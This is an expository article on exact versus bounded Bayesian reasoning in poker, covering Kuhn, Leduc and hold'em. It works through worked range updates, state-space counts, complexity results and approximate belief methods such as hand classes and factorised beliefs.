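# Bounded agents and the limits of exact Bayesian modelling in poker and other stochastic environments

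## What an exact Bayesian poker player would have to model

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to act under uncertainty. An agent that follows it lists the possible states of its environment, assigns each a probability, updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest average payoff. An exact Bayesian agent does this calculation in full, but a bounded agent, which has limited computing time and memory, often has to use a less demanding method. Poker is convenient for studying this difference because its rules are short, its payoffs are counted in chips, and players must act without knowing each other's cards.

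In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, a standard definition given in Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*. For a poker program, the environment is the deck, the table and the other player. The program perceives its own cards, the shared cards and the bets, and acts by betting, calling or folding. On Russell and Norvig's definition, a rational agent takes the action it can expect to do best, given the evidence so far and its prior knowledge. Because rationality in this sense depends on expected success, a player who folds a weak hand to a large bet may have acted rationally even if the bet was a bluff.

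The Bayesian agent expresses both halves of that definition as numbers. Its starting knowledge is a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence. After an observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff across the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior.

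### Chess, backgammon and poker

Chess involves neither chance nor hidden information (facts that matter to the outcome and that some player cannot see). In a 1950 paper, Claude Shannon described how to play it perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations to the end. The tree is finite, but no physical computer could search it all. The Alignment Forum's entry *unbounded analysis* uses this case to distinguish an unbounded solution, which would work given unlimited computing power, from a bounded one, which runs on a real machine. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's paper, and building a program that could do so took several new ideas.

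Backgammon adds dice to a fully visible board, so a program can branch on every roll and weight each branch by its known probability. This enlarges the search tree, but Billings (2006), in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, judged that this kind of chance had never been a major obstacle to world-class play by computers.

Poker has both chance and hidden cards, and the hidden cards change the problem much more than chance does. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player who has seen only their own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands and must act the same way against all of them. A program therefore cannot solve each branch of the game tree separately, as chess programs do. Billings notes that hidden cards also mean theoretically correct play has to be partly random, since a player who bet only with strong cards would reveal that their hand was strong. Another consequence Billings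 notes is that sound play alone does not earn the most against a weak opponent, because the most profitable reply depends on the kind of mistakes the opponent makes.

### The games

Four versions of poker recur in this research, and Kuhn poker is the smallest. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, simplified the game until he could compute every optimal strategy for both players. The deck has three cards, which later writers usually call jack, queen and king, from low to high. Each player puts one chip in the pot and draws a card, and the third card stays unseen. Player 1 passes or bets one chip, and player 2 then has the same choice. Betting in response to a bet is a call, and passing is a fold, which loses the chip already put in. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 then calls or folds. After two passes or a call, the higher card wins the pot. The six possible deals and five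 possible betting sequences give thirty possible plays.

Leduc hold'em has six cards, three ranks in each of two suits. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) describes it as a game built to keep the strategic elements of full poker at a manageable size. Each player puts in one chip, receives one private card and bets. A shared card then appears face up, and the players bet again. Bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets per round. If nobody folds, the players show their cards (the showdown) and the stronger combination of private and shared card wins.

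Texas hold'em uses a 52-card deck. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages: three on the flop, one on the turn, and one on the river. The players bet before the flop and after each stage, and at the showdown each makes the best five-card hand from these seven cards. A heads-up game has two players. Before the deal, one posts a forced bet called the small blind, and the other posts a big blind of twice that size. In heads-up limit hold'em, every bet has a fixed size, and the research version described in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) allows four bets per round. In no-limit, a player may bet any whole amount from a minimum up to their whole stack, which makes the game far larger.

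Researchers report hold'em results in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a game is one deal played to its end. For scale, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) note in *DeepStack* that a player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g, and that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

### Three unknowns

A player in the middle of a hold'em hand does not know which cards are still to come, which cards the opponent holds, or how the opponent plays.

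The cards still to come are the easy part to model. A fair shuffle makes every unseen card equally likely to appear next, so the player can calculate the probabilities from the rules and the remaining cards, much as a backgammon player can for a roll of the dice.

The opponent's cards also begin as a random draw from the unseen cards, but the betting then provides evidence about them. An opponent who raises is more likely to hold some cards than others, and how much more likely depends on how that opponent plays. Moravčík and colleagues stress that the inference is recursive, because the opponent's actions depend on what the opponent has inferred about the player's cards, which depends on the player's own earlier actions.

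The rules give no probabilities for how the opponent plays, so someone has to choose a prior. The evidence for revising that prior is incomplete, because a hand that ends in a fold never reveals the opponent's cards. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, contrasts this with games of perfect information, in which an observer can count what the opponent does at each decision point. In poker the observer often cannot tell which decision point the opponent was at.

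### One exact update

In Kuhn poker, no more cards come after the players have drawn, so only the other two unknowns remain. Suppose that player 1 holds the queen and passes, and player 2 bets. Player 2 must have the jack or the king, and before the bet each had probability 1/2. Suppose also that player 1 knows that, after a pass, player 2 always bets with a king and bets with a jack one time in three.

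Player 2 holds the king and bets with probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and holds the jack and bets with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The total probability of a bet is therefore 2/3, so the posterior probability of the king given a bet is 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 3/4.

The pot now holds 3 chips, 2 from the start and 1 from the bet, and a call costs 1. Calling wins 3 chips with probability 1/4 and loses 1 with probability 3/4, so its expected payoff is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. Folding costs nothing more, so its expected payoff from here is also 0.

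Every number in this calculation comes from the rules except the probability that player 2 bets with each card. Bayes' rule needs these probabilities as likelihoods, so they had to be supplied as an input. If player 2 still bets every king but bets a jack with some other probability *b*, the chance of a king after a bet is 1/(1 + *b*), and calling gains (3*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*) chips relative to folding.

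| How often player 2 bets a jack | Chance of a king after a bet | Gain from calling over folding | Best reply with the queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | −1 | Fold |
| One time in three | 3/4 | 0 | Either |
| One time in two | 2/3 | +1/3 | Call |
| Always | 1/2 | +1 | Call |

The cards, the pot and the observed bet are the same in every row. Billings points out that in full-scale poker, too, an opponent who bluffs too often and one who seldom bluffs are both weak but call for opposite adjustments.

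### Information sets, strategies and equilibrium

When player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet, player 1 cannot tell whether the opponent holds the jack or the king. These two possible game states form an information set, which contains all the game states that the player about to act cannot distinguish. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, count 12 information sets in Kuhn poker, and each player has six.

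A strategy gives a probability for each legal action at each of a player's information sets. Player 2's strategy consists of six numbers, which are the probabilities of betting after a pass and of calling after a bet with each of the three cards. The update above used two of them. A player's range is the probability distribution over the private cards the player may hold, given what has been seen. The bet changed player 2's range from an even split between jack and king to one quarter jack and three quarters king.

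A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. If player 2 never bluffs, player 1's best response is to fold the queen to every bet. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The bluffing rate of one in three in the worked update is the equilibrium rate, which is why calling and folding tied. Kuhn proved that player 2 has exactly one equilibrium strategy, which is to bet a jack one time in three after a pass and call a bet with the queen one time in three. Player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies, which call with the queen between one third and two thirds of the time. If both sides play an equilibrium, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the value of the game.

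Exploitability is how far below the value of the game a strategy falls against its worst-case opponent. Suppose player 2 follows the equilibrium except that they never bluff with the jack. Player 1's best response then wins 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18, so player 2's exploitability is 1/9. If player 2 always bluffs with the jack instead, player 1 calls with the queen, passes with the king to invite the bluff, and wins 1/6 of a chip per hand. Player 2's exploitability is then 2/9.

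A best response can be easy to exploit. Folding the queen every time is a best response to an opponent who bluffs one jack in three, but it loses money once the opponent notices and starts to bluff every jack. Equilibrium play guards against this without any estimate of how the opponent plays, but it does not fully exploit the opponent's other mistakes. An exact Bayesian player needs such an estimate, in the form of a probability distribution over every strategy the opponent might have.

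### The exact rule

Southey and colleagues wrote the exact calculation down for hold'em games. Let α be the player's own strategy, β the opponent's strategy, and O the record of past hands. Let H stand for a complete hand, including every card and every action, and let V(H) be its payoff to the player. The player should choose

α* = argmax_α Σ_H V(H) ∫ P(H | α, β) P(β | O) dβ

For each strategy it could adopt, an exact Bayesian player multiplies the payoff of every possible hand by that hand's probability and adds up the results. It calculates each probability by averaging over all the strategies the opponent might have, weighting each by its posterior probability given the past hands. It then chooses the strategy with the largest total.

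All three unknowns appear in the formula. The sum over H covers the cards still to come and the cards the opponent may hold, and the integral covers the ways the opponent may play. The term P(H | α, β) is the product of the probability of the deal, the probabilities of the player's actions under α, and the probabilities of the opponent's actions under β. The posterior P(β | O) comes from applying Bayes' rule to whole strategies.

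A hand of Kuhn poker illustrates the integral over opponent types. Suppose player 1 assigns probability 1/2 to an opponent who never bluffs with a jack and 1/2 to one who bets a jack two-thirds of the time. Both types always bet a king. When player 1 holds the queen and passes, the first type bets with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 5/6, so a bet raises the probability of the second type from 1/2 to 5/8. Averaged over the two types, the probability that the opponent holds a king is then 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/4. It would also be 3/4 against an opponent known to bluff with a jack one-third of the time, which is the average of the two types' bluffing rates.

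The agreement is an instance of a general theorem, restated by Ganzfried, that a strategy's expected payoff against a probability distribution over opponent strategies equals its expected payoff against the distribution's mean. An exact player can therefore replace the whole posterior with one average opponent when choosing a reply, though computing that average still requires the posterior. The average has to be over whole strategies. For example, if an opponent with two decisions in a hand is equally likely to be someone who always bets or someone who never does, the opponent bets twice with probability 1/2. Averaging each decision separately gives a player who bets half the time at each, and so bets twice with probability 1/4. Player 2 in Kuhn poker acts at most once per hand, so this problem does not arise there.

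Southey and colleagues also show how a program could compute the maximum using expectimax. The program builds a tree of everything the player might see, in order: the player's own cards, shared cards, the opponent's actions and the player's own actions. The opponent's possible cards come only at the bottom, so that no decision can depend on them. The program multiplies the payoff at each end point by the probability that the opponent's actions lead there, averaged over the posterior. It then works back towards the root, adding up the branches wherever the deck or the opponent moves and keeping the best branch wherever the player moves. Since it keeps only one branch at each of the player's moves, the resulting strategy never needs to randomise. An exact Bayesian player bluffs only when a bluff has the highest expected payoff against the opponents it thinks likely, whereas Kuhn's equilibrium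 for player 2 requires bluffing at a fixed rate.

For this formula, Southey and colleagues assume a fair deck, an opponent whose strategy stays the same from hand to hand, and independence between the two players' strategies. They describe the last two assumptions as unrealistic because real opponents learn and adapt. To model such an opponent exactly, a Bayesian player would need a prior over ways of learning, a far larger set of hypotheses than the set of fixed strategies.

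The rule also maximises only the current hand's payoff. In the Kuhn example, calling and folding have the same expected payoff in chips, but only calling leads to a showdown, which reveals whether player 2 was bluffing. If many hands remain against the same opponent, that information could make calling the better choice. *Intelligent Agents* treats such information gathering as part of rationality. To be exact over a whole match, a player would have to compute the sum and the integral above and also account for how what each action might reveal would affect all later hands. Even for a single hand, Southey and colleagues call the exact response "an ideal goal rather than a practical approach".

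## Counting the cost of an exact model

A bounded agent can do an exact calculation only if it can store the numbers and work through them in the time it has. In poker, most of those numbers follow from the rules, so a programmer can count them before writing any code. Johanson counted them for the hold'em games of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where research groups have played their programs against each other since 2006.

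Johanson counts game states, information sets, and the legal actions available across all the information sets. A game state is a full history of the deal and the betting, including the cards hidden from some players. A strategy stores one probability for each legal action at each information set, so the number of actions determines how much memory it takes.

### Limit hold'em

In limit hold'em the legal bets do not depend on the cards, and both players have enough chips to make every bet the rules allow. The number of information sets in a round is therefore the number of card combinations one player can see times the number of betting sequences that lead to a decision in that round.

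A player can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands. The flop is any three of the other 50 cards, which makes 19,600 flops for each hand and 25,989,600 combinations in all. The turn multiplies this by 47 and the river by 46.

Before the flop, eight betting sequences lead to a decision, and seven others end the round with both players still in. Each later round has ten sequences that lead to a decision, and on the flop and turn, nine others lead to the next round. A player can therefore face a decision on the flop after 7 × 10 = 70 betting sequences, on the turn after 7 × 9 × 10 = 630, and on the river after 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 5,670.

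| Round | Card combinations one player can see | Betting sequences leading to a decision | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,326 | 8 | 10,608 |
| Flop | 25,989,600 | 70 | 1,819,272,000 |
| Turn | 1,221,511,200 | 630 | 769,552,056,000 |
| River | 56,189,515,200 | 5,670 | 318,594,551,184,000 |

The game has about 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, and 99.8 per cent of them are on the river. The opponent could hold any of 990 hands at that point, so each river information set contains 990 game states, and the whole game has 3.16 × 10^17 game states.

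That is fewer states than checkers has and, on the figures Johanson quotes, fewer than backgammon (10^20) and far fewer than chess (10^47). Yet Bowling and colleagues point out that a program first won a meaningful match against poker professionals 17 years after another program first won a game against the world checkers champion. Hidden cards make poker harder, because a player on the river has to choose one action for 990 states at once.

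Merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits leaves 1.38 × 10^13 information sets with 3.59 × 10^13 actions among them. At one byte per action, Johanson puts the storage for a strategy at 33 terabytes (of 2^40 bytes each). Computing the strategy takes 523 terabytes of memory, because the usual algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps two eight-byte numbers for each action. These are used to track the average strategy and the accumulated regret, which is the payoff lost by not having played the best fixed choice in hindsight.

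All of this pays for a single strategy, and an exact Bayesian player has to weigh every strategy the opponent might have.

### No-limit hold'em

The multiplication above fails for no-limit hold'em, because the legal bets in each round depend on how many chips the players have already committed. Johanson noticed that a player's options within a round depend only on the chips the player has left, the size of the bet the player faces, and whether checking (passing without a bet) is legal. His program went through these configurations in order and added up the number of ways to reach each one, without traversing the whole game tree. For the largest game, it needed about 400 million counters and nearly two days.

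That game has blinds of $50 and $100 and stacks of $20,000. It has 6.3 × 10^164 game states, and computing a strategy for it with the usual algorithm would take 1.1 × 10^138 yottabytes of memory. A yottabyte is about 10^24 bytes.

Much of this size comes from distinguishing bets that differ by as little as a dollar, though. In 2009 the competition used blinds of $1 and $2 with stacks of $400. Those stacks are also worth 200 big blinds, but the game has only 1.4 × 10^51 states. Multiplying every stake by fifty, while still allowing bets of any whole dollar, raised the count by a factor of more than 10^113. Johanson doubts that a program gains much from telling a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is $20,000. His count applies to a model that treats every distinguishable situation separately, and a program that can safely ignore some of the distinctions can use a smaller model.

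### Where the cost lies

The exact rule from the previous section combines a belief about the opponent's cards, a plan for the rest of the hand, and a belief about how the opponent plays. These three parts require vastly different amounts of computation.

Suppose first that the program knows the opponent's strategy. The opponent may hold any of 1,225 hands before the flop. Each time the opponent acts, the program applies Bayes' rule, which takes one multiplication per possible hand. When shared cards appear, it removes the hands that contain them, leaving 1,081 on the flop, 1,035 on the turn and 990 on the river. The opponent can act at most twelve times in a hand of limit hold'em, so the program needs fewer than 15,000 of these multiplications in total, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a millisecond.

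Against several opponents, the program has to track combinations of hands rather than each hand separately, because two players can't hold the same card. There are 1,381,800 possible combinations for two opponents and about 1.2 × 10^15 for five.

Choosing the best action takes more computation than tracking one opponent's cards, because the value of a call depends on what the player will do after every card and bet that could follow. Bowling and colleagues write that the traditional way to find the best response to a known strategy is to go through the entire game tree. At a billion states a second, this would take ten years for limit hold'em, although newer methods that exploit the structure of the game are much faster. The amount of computation also falls as the hand goes on. By the river no cards are left to come, and only ten betting sequences can still lead to a decision.

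The belief about how the opponent plays is the part of the model that becomes unmanageably large. A deterministic strategy picks one action at every information set, so the number of such strategies is the product of the number of actions at each information set. Player 2 in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions each, which gives 2^6 = 64 deterministic strategies, and a program could easily store a probability for each. Leduc hold'em has 288 information sets, and Bowling and colleagues put the number of deterministic strategies at over 10^86. Even with only two actions at each information set, there would be 2^288, or about 5 × 10^86.

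That figure covers both players. Each acts at 144 of the information sets, so a single opponent still has at least 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, deterministic strategies. In limit hold'em, even with equivalent hands merged, the figure for both players has more than four trillion digits.

Real opponents also randomise, so the exact player needs a prior over probabilities. If each probability were rounded to the nearest tenth, player 2 in Kuhn poker would have 11^6, or about 1.8 million, possible strategies, and one player in Leduc would have roughly 10^150 or more. Neyman (2024) explains more generally, in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, that exact Bayesian inference is intractable because it requires a sum or an integral over a space with very many dimensions.

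Working with a large space can take little computation. If the prior treated the opponent's choices at different information sets as independent, and every hand ended with the cards face up, the program could update each probability separately by counting. Folded hands prevent this because the opponent's cards stay hidden. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker passes with the queen, then folds when player 2 bets. Player 2 held either the jack or the king, and the posterior must include both explanations. Each further hand of this kind doubles the number of explanations, although many are equivalent in Kuhn poker because only the number of jacks and kings matters. A folded hand of hold'em can have about a thousand explanations, so two have about a million and three about a billion. Far fewer of these are equivalent, because the shared cards and the betting change from hand to hand.

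### Worst-case theorems

These counts show that brute force is infeasible, but they do not rule out a cleverer method. To see whether one could exist, we can use complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as its instances get larger.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues define the terms that the theorems use. A problem is an infinite set of instances, each with a yes-or-no answer. Planning becomes a problem of this kind when one picks a threshold and asks whether any plan earns at least that much on average. Finding the best plan is at least as hard as answering that question.

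The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. NP contains those that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it always guessed the solution correctly and only had to check it. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory, and NEXP is like NP but allows exponential time for guessing and checking. Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that P, NP and PSPACE differ, but P and NEXP are known to differ.

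#### Inference

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities. Arrows mark direct dependence, and each quantity has a table of its probabilities given the quantities that point to it. In 1990 Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* specifies that this result applies when the network may have any shape and any subset of its quantities may serve as evidence. Some restricted classes of network require less computation, but *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists a later hardness result, by Wu and Butz, even for singly connected networks, in which at most one path joins any two quantities.

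Encoding the problem 3-SAT as a probability model shows why exact inference is difficult. 3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions, each of the form "this or that or the other", can all hold at once for some choice of values for *n* true-or-false variables. In the model, each variable is a fair coin, each condition is a quantity that depends on three coins, and a final quantity is true when every condition holds. The probability that the final quantity is true is the number of solutions divided by 2^n. An algorithm that could always compute this probability exactly could therefore tell whether a solution exists.

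Approximate inference is also NP-hard in the worst case, as Dagum and Luby proved in 1993, and the coins again show why. A program could find a solution by first estimating the probability that the first coin landed heads, given that all the conditions hold, with any error below 1/2. If the estimate is above 1/2, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has heads. Otherwise the true probability is below one, and some solution has tails. The program then fixes that coin accordingly and moves on to the next, so *n* estimates produce a solution if there is one. This argument depends on the evidence that the conditions hold. Without evidence, a program could estimate any probability to within a small fixed error by simulating the network many times and counting how often each outcome appears.

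In heads-up poker against an opponent whose strategy is known, the hidden hand is a single variable with 1,225 possible values, so neither theorem rules out tracking it.

#### Planning

The standard model of planning with hidden information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent acts on a system whose state it cannot see, and after each action it receives an observation that depends on the state. When the agent can see the state, polynomial-time methods find the best policy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is partly hidden. Bernstein and colleagues restate the result for a process whose number of steps is fixed and smaller than the number of states.

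A POMDP policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might receive. With two possible observations and twenty steps, there are about a million sequences. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* separates out this source of difficulty by requiring the policy to be small. The problem is then complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE in which a machine guesses a policy and evaluates it with a powerful counting step. Requiring a full contingency plan therefore appears to account for some of the difficulty. Much of the difficulty remains without that requirement, because even computing the expected reward of one small policy is complete for PP, which also lies between NP and PSPACE.

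A match against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy is a POMDP. Its hidden state includes both the opponent's cards and the opponent's strategy, so an explicit model needs at least one state for every strategy in the prior. In Leduc, even an algorithm polynomial in the number of states would have to handle 10^43 states.

With no limit on the number of steps, the planning question becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every POMDP. This is true even if later rewards count for less, although a planner can then get arbitrarily close to the best value by ignoring the distant future. The result does not apply to a single hand of poker, which always ends after a limited number of bets. However, no computer can run the universal Bayesian agent, whose prior covers every computable environment.

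#### Several agents

Bernstein and colleagues studied two or more agents that share one reward but each act only on their own observations. Planning for such agents is NEXP-complete when there are fewer steps than states, even if their combined observations would reveal the state. No polynomial-time algorithm for this problem can exist, whereas NP-hardness and PSPACE-completeness are not known to rule one out.

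The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The process gives each agent the location of one square in a grid, and the agent chooses a tile to put there. The agents avoid an expected loss only if the tiles they would choose for all the squares form a single tiling that obeys the rules about neighbouring tiles. The width of the grid is written in binary, so a short description can specify exponentially many squares. The theorem covers agents that share a goal, such as robots on a football team, so it does not apply to heads-up poker, where the players have opposite interests.

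#### Equilibrium in two-player games

Games can be easier to solve when the players have opposite interests. In 1992 Koller and Megiddo introduced the first polynomial-time method for solving games with hidden information. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players must have perfect recall, meaning that neither forgets what they have seen or done. The method's running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree.

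The method, which Bowling and colleagues call the sequence form, avoids listing deterministic strategies. If player 1 in Kuhn poker passes with the queen with probability *p*, and then calls a bet with probability *c*, player 1's choices contribute a factor of *pc* to the probability of this line. Such products make the expected payoff awkward to optimise, so the sequence form treats each one as a single variable, or weight. The weights on "pass, then call" and "pass, then fold" must add up to the weight on "pass". With the opponent's weights held fixed, the expected payoff is a weighted sum, which can be optimised by linear programming, a standard technique for such problems. Player 1 needs 12 weights, one per action at each information set, instead of 64 deterministic strategies, and the reduction is exponential in larger games.

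The guarantee does not extend beyond zero-sum games. Neyman cites a proof by Chen and colleagues (2009) that finding a Nash equilibrium in general games is PPAD-hard, which means no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The guarantee also covers only finding an equilibrium, so it does not shrink the Bayesian player's integral over opponent strategies.

### From the theorems to a particular game

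The hardness theorems concern infinite families of instances, not poker specifically, and guarantee only that some instances are hard. The instances in the proofs, which involve coins tied to logical conditions or agents questioned about tiles, look little like a card game. Limit hold'em with a 52-card deck is a single instance of fixed size. A finite table could hold the answer, so the practical question is whether computing that table is feasible.

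NP-hardness does not specify a running time either. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes fully exponential time, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. NP-hardness results still hold and P versus NP is still open, but NP-hardness no longer suggests fully exponential time. The new bound for 3-SAT quoted in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), 2^O(n log log n/√log n), is only slightly lower.

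Growth rates can also be a poor guide to which algorithm is faster on problems of practical size. Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that even an improved version of that algorithm becomes faster than the best older methods for general 3-SAT only at around 2^8,600,000,000 variables.

A polynomial bound does not guarantee a usable program. According to Bowling and colleagues, efficient linear-programming methods for the sequence form need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets. For limit hold'em, with equivalent hands merged, that square is about 2 × 10^26. In a 1990s paper, Koller and Pfeffer described researchers as "nowhere close to being able to solve huge games such as full-scale poker" and thought it unlikely that they ever would be.

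Johanson's counts gave a better forecast. In 2013 he judged that an exact solution of limit hold'em would need 523 terabytes, too much for conventional hardware, but that better hardware might conceivably make it possible. Two years later, Bowling and colleagues essentially solved the game with a more efficient algorithm and compression that kept storage under 11 terabytes. Reducing storage by the same factor, nearly fifty, would still leave the largest no-limit game needing about 2 × 10^136 yottabytes.

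## Estimating the hidden cards

The methods for estimating an opponent's cards take the opponent's strategy as given, although in practice a program has to estimate that too.

### The range update

Let r(h) be the probability that the opponent holds hand h, and let σ(a | h) be the probability that the opponent's strategy takes action a with that hand, given the betting so far. After the opponent takes action a, the new range is

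r′(h) = r(h) σ(a | h) / Σ_k r(k) σ(a | k)

where the sum runs over every hand k the opponent might hold. The player's own bets need no update of this kind, because the player made them without seeing the opponent's cards.

Suppose a player holds the queen of hearts and the queen of diamonds, and the flop is the jack of clubs, the seven of diamonds and the two of spades. Suppose also that the opponent reaches this point only with a pair of aces, kings or tens, or with an ace and a king, and is equally likely to hold any combination of suits. Each pair can occur in six ways and ace-king in sixteen. The opponent bets the flop, the turn is the four of hearts, and the opponent bets again.

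| Opponent's hand | Combinations | Chance of betting the flop | Weight after flop bet | Chance of betting the turn | Weight after turn bet | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of aces or kings | 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 3/4 |
| Ace-king | 16 | 1/2 | 8 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 |
| Pair of tens | 6 | 2/3 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/8 |

The program multiplies each weight by the chance of the bet, and at the end divides the results by their total, here 16. The queens are ahead of ace-king and tens, so the probability that they are currently the best hand is the combined probability of those two holdings, which falls from 65 per cent before the flop bet to 50 per cent after it and 25 per cent after the turn bet. If the turn had been a king, the program would first have removed the hands containing that card, leaving three of the six pairs of kings and twelve of the sixteen ace-kings.

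### How a range goes wrong

The update multiplies probabilities, so a hand whose probability reaches zero stays at zero. Suppose the opponent in this example holds aces and checks the flop as a trap, but under the program's model an opponent always bets aces and kings there. The check removes both pairs from the range. The program then treats its queens as certain to be ahead, and it will keep calling and raising however strongly the opponent bets. If the opponent takes an action that the model rules out for every remaining hand, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no range.

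A simple protection is to keep every action probability in the model above zero. If the model gives aces and kings a 1 per cent chance of checking the flop, their combined probability is about 1 per cent after the check. A turn bet raises this to about 4 per cent. If the opponent then makes a river raise that aces and kings always make, but the other hands make only one time in ten, the probability rises to 29 per cent. The estimate recovers, though perhaps after the program has lost several bets.

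A model can also become overconfident about an opponent's range by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an opponent with ace-king decides on the flop whether to bluff for the rest of the hand, and chooses to bluff half the time. The flop bet halves the weight of ace-king from 16 to 8, and the turn bet should leave it at 8. A model that treats the two bets as separate decisions halves it again, to 4. A program with this model folds too many good hands to an opponent who keeps betting.

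### Several opponents

Tracking five opponents exactly would require a probability for each of about 1.2 × 10^15 joint hands (1,225 × 1,128 × 1,035 × 946 × 861). At eight bytes each, they would fill more than nine petabytes. A computer that processed a billion probabilities a second would need about two weeks for one update. Five separate ranges would require only 6,125 numbers, but they would not capture the fact that two players can't hold the same card.

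In Skat, a German card game, three players each receive ten of 32 cards, and the last two lie face down. Even with so few players, a player may face up to 2.8 billion states that they cannot tell apart before the first card is played, according to *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2019).

### Grouping hands into classes

One way to shrink a range is to group similar hands and give each group a single probability. *Bayesian Poker* (Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah, 1999) applies this to two-player five-card stud, in which each player has one card face down and four face up. The program uses a Bayesian network that connects each player's current class of hand to the class it may become by the last card, and the opponent's current class to the opponent's visible cards and latest action. It uses this network to compute its chance of winning.

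The first version of the program used the nine standard categories of poker hand and played like a weak amateur. Two of those categories, no pair and one pair, contain about 92 per cent of five-card hands. Among hands without a pair, the program bet too much on mediocre ones and too little on those with an ace. Korb and colleagues split the no-pair and one-pair categories into five each by rank, which made 17 categories in all.

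Adding classes enlarges the probability tables, and some different hands will always share a class. Even with 17 classes, the program does not distinguish a pair of threes from a pair of fours. Korb and colleagues expected this kind of uncertainty to become far more costly in games with larger bets. To keep the network simple, they also assumed that the two players' final hands are independent and that the opponent's action depends only on the opponent's current hand.

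They tested the Bayesian program against one that used the same betting rules but estimated its chance of winning from the known cards alone. It won clearly, which suggests that the betting evidence helped even in this coarse form. It also beat a rule-based program. Against human players, its results did not differ significantly from breaking even, and one experienced amateur won 63 betting units from it over about 450 games.

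### Treating cards as independent

A program can instead keep a separate distribution for each hidden card and multiply them to get the probability of a whole hand. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) uses such a factorised belief for Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Two players with five cards each have 6.2 × 10^13 possible joint hands at the start. The factorised belief needs 260 numbers, because each of the ten cards has a probability for each of the 25 kinds of card, plus one for the card's place being empty, which can happen at the end of the game.

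Both players run the same policy, so each can work out what the other would have done with any cards. After an action, the program samples thousands of complete hands from its current belief and checks which would have led to that action. If the policy would have taken the action in 80 per cent of the samples where a certain card is a red 2, and in 40 per cent of those where it is a white 3, the program multiplies the weights of these two possibilities by 0.8 and 0.4 respectively.

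Separate distributions can contradict each other. Hanabi has only one red 5, yet two cards could each have a probability of 0.6 of being it, which implies 1.2 red 5s on average. Foerster and colleagues correct this by taking each card in turn and subtracting the copies that the other cards probably account for, then recomputing and repeating. They also blend in 1 per cent of a belief based only on hints and card counts, which helps keep the program from ruling out a card too early.

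The program averaged 24.17 points out of 25 over 100,000 test games. A similar learning program without the Bayesian update on actions averaged 23.92. The update left about 40 per cent less uncertainty about the cards than hints and counts alone, partly because the players had developed conventions. For example, after a hint of red or yellow, the other player played their newest card on their next turn more than 80 per cent of the time.

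A poker hand has only two hidden cards, but treating them as independent can cause serious errors. Suppose the opponent's range is half pairs of aces and half pairs of kings. Each card is then an ace half the time and a king half the time. A model that treats the cards as independent would therefore give ace-king a probability of one half, although the range excludes it. It would give a player with a pair of queens an even chance of being ahead, when that player is certainly behind. The repair for Hanabi would not help, because the two cards' separate distributions do not contradict each other.

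An agent can save computation by leaving probabilities out of its beliefs. *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025) describes one type of belief that stores only the logical constraints on each hidden card or piece, and another that adds a probability for each piece's identity. Constraints alone would be of little use in poker, because the rules let a player bet with any hand.

Predicting the cards one at a time can preserve the links between them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) does this for dou dizhu, a card game in which two other players hold the unseen cards. A neural network predicts who holds each unseen card, from highest to lowest, and uses each answer in the next prediction. Such a network could learn that an opponent whose first card is an ace must also have an ace as the second.

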